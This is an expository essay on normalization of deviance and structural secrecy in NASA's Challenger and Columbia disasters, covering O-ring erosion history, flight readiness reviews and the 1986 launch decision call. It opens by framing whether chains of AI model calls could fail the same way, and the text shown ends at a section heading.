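# Normalization of deviance and structural secrecy in the Challenger and Columbia disasters, and whether AI pipelines can fail the same way

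## The shuttle, its two weak points and the reviews that cleared it to fly

Normalization of deviance and structural secrecy are sociological concepts that describe how an organization can do something disastrous that none of its members chose. The sociologist Diane Vaughan set them out in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. The shuttle broke apart that morning, killing its crew of seven. A second shuttle, Columbia, broke up in February 2003, killing seven more people. Engineers had known for years about the fault behind each accident, and NASA's reviews had repeatedly cleared the shuttle to fly with it. Normalization of deviance occurs when people gradually come to treat a departure from a standard as acceptable, through decisions that each seem reasonable at the time. Structural secrecy occurs when an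 organization's division of labor, hierarchy and reporting unintentionally hide how serious a problem is.

The same question now comes up about chains of AI models. A *model call* is one run of an AI model on a given input text, which is the model's only information about the case at hand. An *AI pipeline* does a task through several model calls, each working from what the others pass on. A *handoff* is the text that one call passes to the next in place of its full record. A pipeline therefore has a division of labor and a chain of reports, although it has no career incentives. Whether that is enough for a known danger to get through with no single call at fault depends on how the danger got through at NASA. Explaining that requires some detail about the shuttle's hardware and NASA's paperwork.

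### Boosters, tank and orbiter

Both weak points come from efforts to save money on the shuttle's design. The history here is from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, which President Reagan appointed after the first accident and which reported in June 1986. Around 1970 NASA wanted a fully reusable two-stage craft, at an estimated development cost of $10 billion to $13 billion, but neither Congress nor the White House budget office liked the figure. NASA's engineers then moved the propellant out of the orbiter, the winged part that carries the crew, and into a disposable external tank. They also chose solid-fuel boosters over liquid-fuel ones, mainly because solids would cost less to develop. In the resulting design, the orbiter rode on the side of a very large tank, with a solid rocket strapped to each side of the tank.

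The two boosters supplied about 80 percent of the thrust at liftoff and burned for roughly two minutes. Each had a steel motor case 12 feet across and almost 116 feet long. The contractor, Morton Thiokol, filled each case's four segments with propellant in Utah and sent them by rail to Florida, where workers stacked them upright. NASA called the three joints they closed there *field joints*. At each joint, a steel tongue (the tang) on the upper segment slid into a U-shaped groove (the clevis) on the lower segment, and 177 steel pins held the two together.

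That left a thin gap between the tang and the inner wall of the groove, and hot gas would escape through it unless something sealed it. Two rubber O-rings, each just over a quarter of an inch thick, ran all the way around the case to seal the gap, a primary ring and a secondary one behind it as a backup. Workers packed the joint with putty on the side toward the propellant. According to the Presidential Commission, gas pressure at ignition was supposed to push on the putty, which would compress the air ahead of it like a piston, and the compressed air would drive the primary ring into the gap. This had to happen very early, because the same rising pressure also widened the gap, which was fully open after about six tenths of a second. If the ring seated late, gas could blow past it and burn the rubber.

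In that design, the putty was a heat barrier meant to keep combustion gas from reaching the rubber O-rings. The Presidential Commission found that neither Thiokol nor NASA expected hot gas to touch the rings, much less burn part of them away. The designers' standard therefore allowed for no O-ring damage.

The other weak point was on the external tank, which held liquid oxygen at minus 297 degrees Fahrenheit and liquid hydrogen at minus 423. Without insulation, the propellants would boil, and thick ice would form on the outside of the tank and could break off at launch. So the manufacturer sprayed most of the tank with an inch or two of foam, similar to the canned foam sold in hardware stores. The foam was thickest over the fittings of the *bipod*, the pair of struts that held the orbiter's nose to the tank. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003),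 workers sprayed the foam there by hand, shaved it into a ramp and inspected it only by eye, although hand-spraying tended to leave hidden voids.

Anything that came loose up there could hit the orbiter, which had an aluminum skin. During reentry, the wing's leading edge could reach 2,750°F, while the aluminum underneath had to stay below 350°F. Panels of reinforced carbon protected the nose and the wing's leading edge, and about 30,000 ceramic tiles, mostly air by volume, protected much of the rest. Parts of this heat shield were so soft that lightly pressing a thumbnail into them left a mark. The Board found that on Columbia's last flight, a piece of foam from the bipod ramp broke through the left wing's leading edge during launch, and hot gas entered the wing there during reentry.

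NASA's specification for the shuttle, reprinted by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, required a design that would not shed ice or other debris that could endanger the crew, the vehicle or the mission. Another clause read, "No debris shall emanate from the critical zone of the External Tank". The only exception was for material that wore away normally in the heat of the climb, which would not seem to include a chunk of foam. The designers relied on these clauses when they set the strength of the heat shield. Its tiles and carbon panels had to survive only impacts of less than 0.006 foot-pounds, about the energy of a nickel that has fallen six or seven inches.

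### Who answered for what

NASA divided responsibility for the shuttle among three of its field centers. Johnson Space Center in Houston managed the orbiter, which Rockwell built. Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, managed the main engines, the boosters and the external tank, which Martin Marietta (later Lockheed Martin) built in New Orleans. Kennedy Space Center in Florida assembled, checked and launched the shuttle.

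NASA also divided shuttle management into four levels. Level I was headquarters in Washington, under the Associate Administrator for Space Flight. Level II was the program office at Johnson, which was responsible for the shuttle as a whole. Level III consisted of the project managers at the centers, each responsible for one part of the hardware, and Level IV consisted of the contractors. A report of a damaged O-ring therefore had to pass from Utah to Alabama to Texas to Washington. Foam strikes involved two centers from the start, because the foam came off a tank that Marshall managed and hit an orbiter that Johnson managed. No single project was responsible for both the cause and the damage.

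Headquarters had little ability to check what lower levels told it. The chief engineer, who was responsible for safety across the agency, had a staff of 20. The Presidential Commission found that one of them spent a quarter of the working week on the shuttle's reliability and quality assurance, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director who oversaw the hardware's development.

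### Criticality labels and waivers

Long before any particular flight, engineers considered what would happen if each part of the shuttle failed under the worst conditions, and they labeled the part accordingly. *Criticality 1* meant that failure would lead to loss of the crew or the vehicle, *Criticality 2* meant loss of the mission, and *Criticality 3* covered everything else. An added R, for redundant, meant that the part had a backup and that both would have to fail to cause the loss. The Criticality 1 parts went into a *Critical Items List*. Each entry gave the ways the part could fail, the effect, and a "rationale for retention", the argument for flying with it anyway. The entry that Marshall wrote for the field joint in December 1982 lists the effect as loss of mission, vehicle and crew.

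A part like that did not meet NASA's 1977 requirement that every subsystem be at least *fail-safe*, meaning that it could suffer one failure and the crew could still end the mission safely. The rule exempted a few things for which nobody could build a backup, including the heat shield. A speaker quoted by Spaceflight Now after the Columbia accident said NASA had acknowledged from the very beginning that the heat shield was Criticality 1 with no backup. Other parts that fell short needed a *waiver*, a signed permission to fly without meeting the requirement. The field joint was first classified as Criticality 1-R because it had a second O-ring. When Marshall removed the R that same December, the joint needed a waiver, which Levels II and I signed in March 1983.

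A waiver was an ordinary document with signatures and a distribution list, and the people who signed it were following procedure rather than ignoring a problem.

### One anomaly on its way up

An *anomaly* is any hardware behavior that the design did not predict or allow. For example, workers taking apart a booster that parachuted into the sea might find a char mark three hundredths of an inch deep on a seal near the igniter. The anomaly is small, but the seal should have come back clean, and another shuttle is due to fly in six weeks.

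The mark is next assessed in the *Flight Readiness Review*, where contractors and managers certified each shuttle for launch. At Level IV, the first stage, Thiokol's engineers measure the char and open a problem report labeled with the seal's criticality. They cut a notch deeper than the char into a spare seal, find that it still holds pressure, and write up the result as a reason to fly. A senior vice president chairs the company's own review, and Thiokol certifies in writing that its motors are ready.

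At Level III, the mark goes before a series of boards at Marshall. The manager of the motor project hears about it first, then the manager of the whole booster, then the Shuttle Projects Office, then the director of the center. A NASA chart from the hearings of the Presidential Commission lists seven boards, from the contractor's to the one at headquarters. Each board has more hardware to review than the one below it and less time for any one seal, so briefings got shorter on the way up. For one real booster problem in February 1985, the Commission reproduced 26 charts from the presentation to the booster project manager and two from the presentation at headquarters 13 days later.

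Next, at Level II, every part of the program confirms to the program manager at Johnson that it has finished building, assembling and testing its hardware, and includes the contractors' certificates. About two weeks before launch, the Associate Administrator chairs the Level I review, a conference of center directors, project managers and senior people from the contractors. By then the char mark may be only one line on a chart, perhaps with the remark that it lies "within experience base", meaning the range of damage or conditions that shuttles have already flown with and survived. One more meeting follows on the day before launch to close any open items and go over new anomalies and the weather.

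Nobody in this imagined chain has lied or skipped a step. But only the people at the top can weigh the seal against everything else on the vehicle, and all they know about it is what the level below chose to put on a chart. Each briefing is a handoff as defined above.

A project could also log the mark as a formal flight anomaly, which Level II then had to review and close. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, the label "In-Flight Anomaly" in the later shuttle years meant that a named part of NASA had to fix the problem before the next launch or prove that it did not threaten the vehicle or crew. But Arnold Aldrich, who ran Level II in 1986, told the Presidential Commission that an item fell outside the anomaly-reporting channel if the project did not class it as an anomaly.

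The strongest flag was a *launch constraint*. Under a 1980 Marshall letter, any open problem labeled 1, 1-R, 2 or 2-R was a constraint until engineers had resolved it or had enough reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, described a milder requirement to the Presidential Commission. He took a constraint to mean that the project had to present its data at the readiness review and show that the latest damage was still within the experience base. Mulloy could both impose a constraint on the boosters and waive it. NASA's rules required the project to tell Level II about any constraint, but did not require every level of management to consider it.

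The review had changed little by the time Columbia flew in 2003. Senior managers still met about two weeks before launch, and by signing the Certificate of Flight Readiness they accepted the remaining risk. By then, NASA used the term *in family* for problems it had already encountered, analyzed and understood.

### What "deviance" means here

Sociologists use "deviance" for any departure from what a group expects, whether or not anyone did wrong, though in everyday English the word suggests misconduct. A charred O-ring is deviant in the sociological sense because the designers expected a clean one, and so is a piece of foam that hits a tile. The people involved can be thoroughly conscientious, like a manager who carefully follows the waiver rules when exempting hardware from a requirement.

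Whether a fault counts as an anomaly also depends on the standard used. The char mark on the imagined seal departs from the original design every time it appears, but it departs from past flights only the first time. Even the Presidential Commission, when it criticized NASA's reporting, defined anomalies as "unexpected events or unexplained departures from past experience". Under that definition, a fault that recurs and has some explanation is no longer an anomaly.

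## How O-ring damage was accepted flight by flight, 1977 to 1985

Engineers found the fault in the booster joint more than three years before the shuttle first flew. In September 1977 they filled a motor case with water and raised the pressure to about one and a half times that of a burning motor. The tang and the inner wall of the clevis bent apart, although the engineers had expected the pressure to push them together and squeeze the O-rings tighter. The case walls were thinner than the joint, so they bulged outward and pried it open, which engineers called *joint rotation*. Arnold Thompson, who supervised structures work at Thiokol, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that the joint opened by as much as 52 thousandths of an inch. The O-rings were 280 thousandths thick, and they sealed only while they touched the metal on both sides.

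Both rings leaked in that test, but only near the end of 20 cycles of pressure and release, according to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of the Marshall center's history *Power to Explore*. Thiokol's engineers thought each cycle had pushed the rubber further into the gap until it bunched up and tore. They took the test as good news because the joint had survived so many cycles first. They proposed to assemble the joints more carefully and to tighten them with shims, small metal clips that fit between the tang and the outer wall of the clevis.

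Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, disagreed. In October 1977 he called leaving the design alone "unacceptable" and recommended a new tang. He drafted memos in January 1978 and January 1979, which his superior, John Miller, signed. In the second, they objected that rotation could pull the secondary ring completely off its sealing surface. Ray also took the data to two seal manufacturers, and one told him the gap was larger than any it had seen. The Presidential Commission found no reply to the memos, and apparently Thiokol never received them.

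Marshall's managers had reasons to side with the contractor. All seven full-scale test firings between 1977 and early 1980 ended without a leak. Marshall's own specialists mostly knew liquid-fuel engines, and its director, William Lucas, later said the center had relied heavily on Thiokol's knowledge of solid rockets. Ray and Miller wanted a different joint on later hardware, but they weren't asking anyone to stop the program. When their managers kept refusing the new joint, they pushed for stricter assembly rules.

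But the joints in these firings were better protected than those on a flight motor. After putting a test motor together, engineers crawled down the hollow core of the propellant and packed extra putty into any gaps. In 1980 a NASA committee reviewing the shuttle before its first flight asked for harder tests, including a burst test with one O-ring removed and firings with the propellant at 40 to 90°F. NASA answered that tests already done or under way were enough, and the committee accepted this.

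### Criticality 1-R, then Criticality 1

In November 1980 NASA put the joint on the Critical Items List as Criticality 1-R, but the entry's text was hard to reconcile with that label. According to the entry, rotation loosened the secondary ring once the pressure passed about 40 percent of its expected maximum, and nobody knew whether the ring would still seal if the primary failed after that. Arnold Aldrich, who later became the Level II manager, told the Presidential Commission that he would have called such a part Criticality 1.

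High-pressure tests in 1982 persuaded Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the secondary ring, and on December 17 they changed the joint's classification from Criticality 1-R to Criticality 1. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later wrote that the joint was raised to Criticality 1 and then lowered to 1-R, but the dated documents in volume 1, chapter 6 of the Presidential Commission's report show no such demotion. The mistake may have arisen because several Thiokol and Marshall documents still called the joint 1-R long after the change.

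The managers who approved the new label did not think the joint had become more dangerous. Judson Lovingood, deputy head of Marshall's Shuttle Projects Office, explained that the backup would be missing only if the parts were at the unlucky extreme of their permitted sizes and the primary ring failed after the joint had already rotated. Glynn Lunney, who then ran Level II, understood it the same way when he dealt with the waiver in March 1983. Neither the Critical Items List nor the waiver contained this qualification, so anyone who had only the documents would have concluded that the joint depended on a single ring. Michael Weeks, who signed for headquarters, said that people in the program thought of the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things we had".

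The belief in a backup also rested on Thiokol's measurements of how far the joint opened, which Ray and Miller disputed. In August 1985 the two organizations were still planning a "referee" test to settle the dispute.

### From no damage to "allowable" damage

Hot gas damaged the rings in two ways. A jet coming through a hole in the putty could burn a pit in a ring that had already sealed. Engineers called this *impingement erosion*. Gas could also slip past a ring that had not sealed yet and leave soot behind the ring. This *blow-by* burned rubber away much faster. Both also occurred in the *nozzle joint*, which connects the nozzle to the bottom of the motor case and has two O-rings of its own.

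The table lists the flights that mattered most to the argument over the O-rings, using measurements the Presidential Commission collected. Depths are in thousandths of an inch. NASA's later flight codes do not follow launch order, so it is easier to count launches.

| Flight | Joint temperature | Damage | Explanation at the time | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (STS-2), Nov. 1981 | 70°F | 53 deep, field joint | Hole in the putty | Handle putty differently; no discussion in the next readiness reviews |
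| 10 (41-B), Feb. 1984 | 57°F | 40 deep, field joint; 39, nozzle joint | Holes in the putty | "Acceptable" |
| 12 (41-D), Aug. 1984 | 70°F | 28 deep, field joint; 46, nozzle joint, with first blow-by | Holes in the putty | "Allowable" |
| 15 (51-C), Jan. 1985 | 53°F | 38 and 10 deep, two field joints, with blow-by; heat on one secondary ring | Record cold | Acceptable risk |
| 17 (51-B), Apr. 1985 | 75°F | 171 deep on primary and 32 on secondary, nozzle joint | Bad seal that the leak check missed | Stronger leak check; launch constraint, waived for each flight |
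| 22 (61-A), Oct. 1985 | 75°F | 75 deep, nozzle joint; blow-by in two field joints | Familiar erosion | "Within previously accepted experience" |

The erosion on flight 2 was the deepest found in a field joint before the Challenger accident. Marshall's engineers traced it to a hole in the putty about the width of a pencil. They thought humid air had made the putty tacky during assembly, and they expected refrigeration to fix the problem. Marshall notified headquarters, but nobody brought up the erosion in the readiness reviews for flight 3, and Marshall did not assign it a number in its problem-tracking system. The fix may have seemed to work for a while, because inspectors found no field-joint erosion on six of the next seven flights, and the boosters from the other flight sank before anyone could inspect them.

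Two changes in 1983 and 1984 made matters worse. The maker of the putty stopped producing it, and the replacement was harder to pack. Technicians also increased the pressure of the leak test, in which they pumped nitrogen into the space between each joint's two rings. At the original 50 pounds per square inch, the putty alone could hold the gas in and hide a bad ring, so they went to 100 and then, for field joints from flight 10 onward, to 200. The stronger test reliably exposed bad rings, but it also blew holes in the putty, and the holes later directed jets of hot gas at the rubber. According to a 1986 U.S. House report, the erosion had lined up with the holes on numerous occasions.

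The Presidential Commission's figures suggest that the higher pressure made damage much more common. Inspectors found one damaged field joint in the first nine flights, but after the change they found erosion or blow-by in field joints on more than half of later flights. The share of flights with nozzle-joint damage rose from 12 percent at 50 pounds to 56 percent at 100 and 88 percent at 200. Engineers at both organizations knew that the check made holes, but they kept the higher pressure because they considered it more important to know that each ring could seal.

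When flight 10 came back with two eroded rings, Thiokol and Marshall had to justify launching flight 11, so they relied on a calculation of the most damage a ring could suffer. Gas flows through a hole in the putty only until it fills the small space in front of the ring, which limits how much rubber it can burn away. Thiokol calculated a maximum of 90 thousandths of an inch. In a laboratory test, a ring with 95 thousandths cut away still sealed at three times the motor's pressure. Thiokol and Marshall concluded that they had a margin of 5 thousandths and that the joint would stay sealed even after the worst erosion.

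That margin was only about 5 percent, and it depended on the assumption that the primary ring sealed at all. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, later described the margin to the Presidential Commission as a factor of two and a half. He was comparing the 53 thousandths of an inch eroded on flight 2 with later tests in which a ring sealed after losing 125 thousandths. But the boards that approved flight 11 in March 1984 had relied on the margin between 90 and 95 thousandths.

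The calculation gave the reviews a new standard, a limit of 95 thousandths of an inch. A ring burned 40 thousandths deep easily met it, though it had failed the designers' standard. Marshall first described such erosion as "acceptable" in its presentations that March, and as "allowable" by September.

Keith Coates, a Marshall engineer, wrote that Thiokol's plan for resolving the problem was "very weak". Miller warned that if the putty failed as a heat barrier, gas could burn both rings and destroy the vehicle. George Morefield, chief engineer at another booster contractor, accepted that enough rubber remained but pointed out that if a jet burned through the primary ring, it would then hit the secondary in the same way. Headquarters approved flight 11 but told Mulloy to formally review how workers sealed the joints. NASA classed this as an action "outside the Flight Readiness Review", so launches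 could continue without it. Thiokol sent a plan in May 1984 and finished the work in August 1985, after nine more launches.

### The cold launch of January 1985

Flight 15 launched on January 24, 1985, after several days of severe cold. The air had warmed to the 60s by then, but engineers later calculated that the O-rings were still at 53°F, colder than on any earlier flight. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, inspected the boosters and found that gas had gone past the primary rings in two field joints. In one joint, black grease covered 110 degrees of the circle behind the ring, and heat had reached a secondary ring for the first time. Chemical analysis found products of both the putty and the O-ring in the grease. Boisjoly described the primary ring as racing to seal before the gas burned too much of it away.

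Mulloy sent an urgent request for a full history of the erosion, and on February 8 Thiokol gave Marshall its most detailed account so far. It suggested for the first time that cold might be to blame. A cold ring is smaller and harder, so it moves more slowly into a gap that opens within a fraction of a second. Thiokol concluded that low temperature had "enhanced probability" of blow-by and that the next flight could behave the same way, but that the condition was acceptable. In *Pre-Disaster Background*, Boisjoly says that NASA managers insisted on softening the point about cold for the higher boards. Mulloy objected to the point on technical grounds. He saw no correlation because rings had eroded on warm flights too, including flight 2 at 70°F.

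This briefing shrank from 26 charts to two. The version for headquarters on February 21 did not mention temperature, and it justified accepting the risk on the grounds that the gas had acted only briefly and the joint had a backup. NASA had officially stopped counting on that backup two years earlier. But the blackened grease partly reassured Thiokol's engineers, because gas had got past the primary ring and the secondary ring had held.

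In March Thompson had technicians run a simple bench test on the rubber. They squeezed an O-ring between two flat plates, brought it to a set temperature and pulled the plates apart slightly more slowly than the joint opens in flight. At 100°F the ring kept touching both plates. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact when they stopped the test after ten minutes. A field joint has about 0.6 seconds to seal. The test showed that cold rubber could not follow the metal by itself. It could not show that a cold joint would leak, because the plates did not reproduce the gas pressure that helps push a ring into place. According to Boisjoly, Thiokol's engineering managers thought the result too sensitive to release, and NASA first saw it on July 1.

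### A secondary ring erodes

Flight 17 launched in warm weather at the end of April 1985, but nobody took apart its left nozzle joint until June 25. The gas had burned 171 thousandths of an inch out of the primary ring, which had apparently never sealed, and 32 thousandths out of the secondary ring, which did seal. Nobody had seen a secondary ring erode before. The primary ring had lost nearly twice the supposed maximum of 90 thousandths, which a newer analysis had lowered to 70.

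The engineers had an explanation within days. Technicians had checked that joint at only 100 pounds, and tests showed that the putty alone could hold that much pressure. The engineers concluded that the primary ring had never been able to seal and that the leak check had missed it. They reasoned that the calculated limit was still good because it applied only to rings that sealed, and that a check at 200 pounds would catch the others. The damage to the secondary ring was also well below the 125 thousandths of an inch that rings had survived in hot-gas tests, according to the problem report quoted at the Presidential Commission's hearings. A limit calculated for the primary ring had thus become a reason to accept damage to its backup. On July 2 Mulloy presented the problem to headquarters as closed.

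Thiokol also had a computer model called ORING, which showed that burning through a sealed primary ring was improbable. *The Challenger Accident* points out that the model drew on flights and tests that had not ended in disaster, so it was bound to show little evidence of danger.

After the accident, Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Presidential Commission, asked why damage that refuted the analysis for the nozzle joint had not cast doubt on the analysis for the field joint. Mulloy answered that the field joints were already getting the 200-pound check. That was a fair answer for a ring that was faulty at assembly, but it did not address a good ring that sealed too late because the rubber was cold.

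Mulloy responded to flight 17 by putting a launch constraint on the nozzle joint in July, and he then waived it for each of the next six flights, through January 1986. The waivers were proper by his own reading of a constraint, because he had concluded each time that the damage was within the experience base. The field joint, where the secondary ring was less reliable, got no constraint. The Presidential Commission found no mention of the constraint or the waivers in any readiness briefing, and managers at Levels I and II apparently did not know about them. Thiokol's witnesses said they had not known either, although the company's letters cited the number of the report that imposed the constraint.

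### The memos and the headquarters briefing

Boisjoly was more worried about the field joint. Its secondary ring was a less secure type than the one that had saved flight 17, and the March test suggested that it could not keep up as the joint's metal parts moved apart. On July 31 he wrote to Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering. He warned that if the same thing happened in a field joint, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held, and the result could be "loss of human life". The Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials* has the full text. Boisjoly asked for a full-time team to fix the joint but did not ask Thiokol to stop flying. His superior countersigned the memo and stamped it "company private", and few people saw it before the accident. Thompson wrote on August 22 that the problem had "lately become acute". Like Boisjoly, he assumed flights would continue, and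 he recommended thicker shims and slightly fatter O-rings in the meantime.

On August 19, Thiokol and Marshall managers reviewed the whole erosion history at NASA headquarters. They reported erosion on 5 of 111 primary rings in field joints and 12 of 47 in nozzle joints. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" and wanted work on it to speed up. They also concluded that it was safe to keep flying if every joint passed the 200-pound leak check, the procedure that blew holes in the putty. According to *The Challenger Accident*, Marshall had evidently told Thiokol to drop a sentence from the conclusions about low temperatures making the sealing problem worse. The Presidential Commission still judged that headquarters had heard enough to require a fix before the next flight.

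A permanent fix was planned. In July Marshall had ordered 72 steel case segments with a lip that would stop the joint from rotating, and the August plan was to introduce the new design in 27 months. Thiokol's task force had listed 43 possible designs for the field joint. But the company had assigned only five of its 2,500 engineers to the task force full-time, and Boisjoly complained that a purchase request needed approval from six to eight people. Robert Ebeling, another member, began his October 1 report with the word "HELP!"

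Ebeling came to believe that Thiokol should not ship any more motors until it had fixed the seals. When the Presidential Commission asked whether he had voiced this concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people." Marshall's managers later said they had known of delays but never heard anyone at Thiokol call the motors unsafe to fly.

Thiokol's contract gave the company little financial incentive to hurry the redesign. Thiokol could earn up to 14 percent of the contract's value for saving money and delivering on time, but at most 1 percent for safety. It also paid for the redesign with its own money. To get more from NASA, it would have had to file a change request acknowledging a failure in its own design.

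### Why the cold tests waited

Research on cold rings had to compete for these same scarce people and machines, and almost everything engineers believed in 1985 made it a low priority. The January freeze had been, in Thiokol's words, the "worst case temperature change in Florida history", and the Online Ethics Center's *Representation and Misrepresentation* describes it as weather expected once in 100 years. If cold had caused the damage on flight 15, the damage was unlikely to recur, and Thiokol did not ask for a minimum launch temperature for the rings. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave two further reasons for the low priority. The erosion on the primary rings was within the experience base, at 38 thousandths of an inch against 53 on flight 2, and the secondary ring, still considered a backup, had not eroded.

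Then flight 17, launched at 75°F, came back with much worse damage, which turned attention to putty and leak checks. Nobody at Thiokol or Marshall compared temperatures across all the flights, including those with no damage, so Mulloy's doubts about the cold went untested. More resiliency tests were requested in September but not scheduled to take place until January 1986.

### Off the list

Erosion continued on flights through the autumn, and the reviews barely discussed it. On flight 22, gas burned 75 thousandths of an inch out of a nozzle ring, more than the earlier analysis's maximum of 70. Mulloy reported it as within accepted experience, which by then included the 171 thousandths from flight 17. Flight 23 had two eroded rings and more blow-by, and on December 11 headquarters heard that there had been no anomalies. Mulloy later explained that NASA had accepted and expected erosion, so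 it no longer counted as an anomaly to resolve before the next launch.

The problem also came off Marshall's tracking list. James Kingsbury, the center's engineering director, had written in September that the seals needed priority attention. In December, according to Brian Russell of Thiokol, Marshall sent word that Kingsbury wanted problems closed if they had been open for six months or more. Normally a problem was closed when somebody had fixed it and verified the fix. Russell nevertheless wrote up 17 reasons for closing the erosion reports, mostly tests and plans, and Thiokol sent the request on December 10. Asked why he would close a problem he was still trying to solve, Russell told the Presidential Commission, "Because I was asked to do it."

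Marshall's staff logged the request on December 18 and marked the problem closed on January 23, 1986, five days before Challenger's launch. Mulloy and Lawrence Wear, who managed the motor project under him, testified that they had rejected the request and that the entries were a clerical error. At the reviews for Challenger, the quality representative who normally reminded each board of open problems did not mention the O-rings, because the system listed the problem as closed.

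## The launch decision and the first inquiries, 1986

Challenger's last mission was the shuttle program's 25th flight. NASA called off a launch attempt on January 27, 1986, because of crosswinds, and managers rescheduled it for 9:38 the next morning, although forecasters expected overnight temperatures in the low 20s. At a 2 p.m. meeting on the 27th, they discussed what the cold might do to the launch pad's drains, emergency showers and fire-suppression system. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, nobody at the meeting brought up the O-rings.

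At about 1 p.m. Lawrence Wear, the Marshall manager who ran the motor project, asked a Thiokol manager whether the company was worried about the forecast, and what it had said about cold after flight 15. The question reached Utah by telephone, and Robert Ebeling called the seal engineers together. He then phoned Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy. McDonald got him a forecast of about 26°F at launch time and told him to involve Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering. McDonald wanted engineers, not program managers, to recommend a launch temperature.

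Two Marshall managers came away from a first conference call at 5:45 p.m. with different impressions. Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol wanted a delay, and he suggested warning Arnold Aldrich, the Level II manager in Houston. Lovingood's boss, Stanley Reinartz, who headed the Shuttle Projects Office, had heard only questions that needed looking into. At about 7 p.m. Reinartz told Marshall's director, William Lucas, about the concern but decided not to tell Aldrich.

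### Thirty-four people on a telephone line

The main call began at about 8:45 p.m. Eastern time. Fourteen people were in Utah, 15 at Marshall in Alabama and five at Kennedy in Florida. Thiokol employed 18 of the 34 and NASA the other 16. They had no video link and relied on charts, some handwritten, that Thiokol had faxed at the last minute. The Presidential Commission noted that nobody had thought to invite a safety engineer.

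Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's seal specialist, argued that cold would delay the seal. Bench tests had shown that a ring could keep touching the metal for the first 170 milliseconds after ignition, so he had felt comfortable flying in normal weather. Between 170 and 330 milliseconds, a ring was less likely to seal. Cold would harden the rubber and thicken the grease around it, so the primary ring might not seat until that later period, when the secondary ring might no longer be able to take over. He later compared sealing the joint with a cold ring to shoving a brick into a crack instead of a sponge.

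Marshall's people asked Boisjoly to quantify this, but he could say only that the forecast was "away from goodness in the current data base". Someone pointed out that flight 22 also had blow-by, at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that he had inspected the hardware from both flights and that the blow-by on flight 15, at 53°F, was much worse. When they asked for more data, he said that he and Arnold Thompson had been trying to get it since October.

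Lund then gave Thiokol's recommendation not to launch with the O-rings below 53°F. That was simply the coldest they had been on any flight. The engineers were now arguing against a launch by citing the same experience base that managers had long used to justify flying.

The 53°F limit was awkward because the flight at that temperature had the worst blow-by of any field joint so far, so it hardly showed that 53°F was safe. Thiokol also had results from colder tests. It had fired four motors on the ground with rings at 47 to 50°F, and the rings had held, according to a defense of the engineers' conduct that night by Robison, Boisjoly and colleagues (2002). Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster project manager, testified that the charts also included two tests in which a ring sealed at 30°F, though these used a laboratory device rather than a real joint.

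Mulloy, on the line from Kennedy, asked Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster program at Thiokol, for a formal recommendation. Kilminster said that he could not recommend launching against his engineers' advice. Mulloy then explained why the data had not persuaded him. NASA had accepted since 1982 that the joint might have only one working seal, and he saw nothing in the charts to suggest that this seal would fail. He also objected that Thiokol was proposing a launch rule for joint temperature on the eve of a launch, after 24 flights without one, and that the rule might force NASA to wait until April. He told the Presidential Commission that this was the context of a widely quoted remark, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?", though he did not confirm the wording.

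George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled by Thiokol's reasoning but would not launch over the contractor's objection. So at about 10:30 p.m., Thiokol could have stopped the launch by repeating its objection.

Kilminster instead asked for five minutes to talk privately. Just before the Utah group went off the line, McDonald asked his colleagues to consider Hardy's point that the secondary O-ring would be in position to seal while gas was getting past the primary. McDonald opposed the launch, but Hardy took the remark as support for it.

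### The caucus

The discussion was supposed to take five minutes but lasted thirty. Jerald Mason, the senior vice president in charge of the Utah plant, opened by saying that they had to make a management decision. Thompson walked to the managers' end of the table with a pad and sketched the joint again. Boisjoly showed the managers photographs of the blackened grease from flight 15. Each man stopped when he saw that he was not persuading them. According to Boisjoly, no engineer in the room spoke in favor of launching.

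Mason remembered a different discussion, in which the managers were reassured by tests where a ring had sealed after losing 125 thousandths of an inch. That result had not come across clearly on the call. They concluded that the primary ring could erode three times as deeply as in the previous worst case and still seal, but the factor of three was correct only in comparison with flight 15, not flight 2. They also concluded that if the primary ring did not seal, the secondary would.

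Four managers made the final decision without polling the engineers: Mason, Kilminster, Lund and Calvin Wiggins, who headed the space division. Lund had presented the engineers' recommendation himself an hour or two earlier. Mason told him to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund went along with the others.

Meanwhile, at Kennedy, McDonald told Mulloy that he did not see how NASA could launch below 40°F, the bottom of the motor's certified range. Mulloy replied that the 40°F limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was 55°F. McDonald called this "asinine", because that much propellant would cool by only a few degrees even after hours at 100 below zero. He said he would not want to defend the launch to a board of inquiry.

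At about 11 p.m. Kilminster came back on the line and read out a recommendation to launch. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Every site had been on mute during the caucus, and Mulloy testified that he knew nothing about what had happened in Utah. Marshall's managers had heard a contractor raise a concern, reconsider it and withdraw it.

Managers further up heard even less. At about 11:30 Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Aldrich about the booster recovery ships, which were struggling in heavy seas, and briefly about ice on the pad. They did not mention the O-rings. Mulloy later explained that the matter belonged to Level III, which had resolved it without breaking any launch rule. At 5 a.m. he and Reinartz told Lucas that some people at Thiokol had worried about the cold but that everyone now agreed, and they showed him Kilminster's signed fax. Lucas, who had no formal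 place in the launch approval chain, did not pass the news on.

On the morning of the launch, a crew inspecting for ice measured the boosters' surface temperatures with an infrared thermometer. The temperature was about 25°F on the left booster and 8°F near the bottom of the right one. The crew did not report the readings because no launch rule covered surface temperature. Challenger lifted off at 11:38 a.m. and broke apart 73 seconds later. The Presidential Commission traced the accident to the lowest field joint on the right booster, where the seals had failed.

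### Who had to prove what

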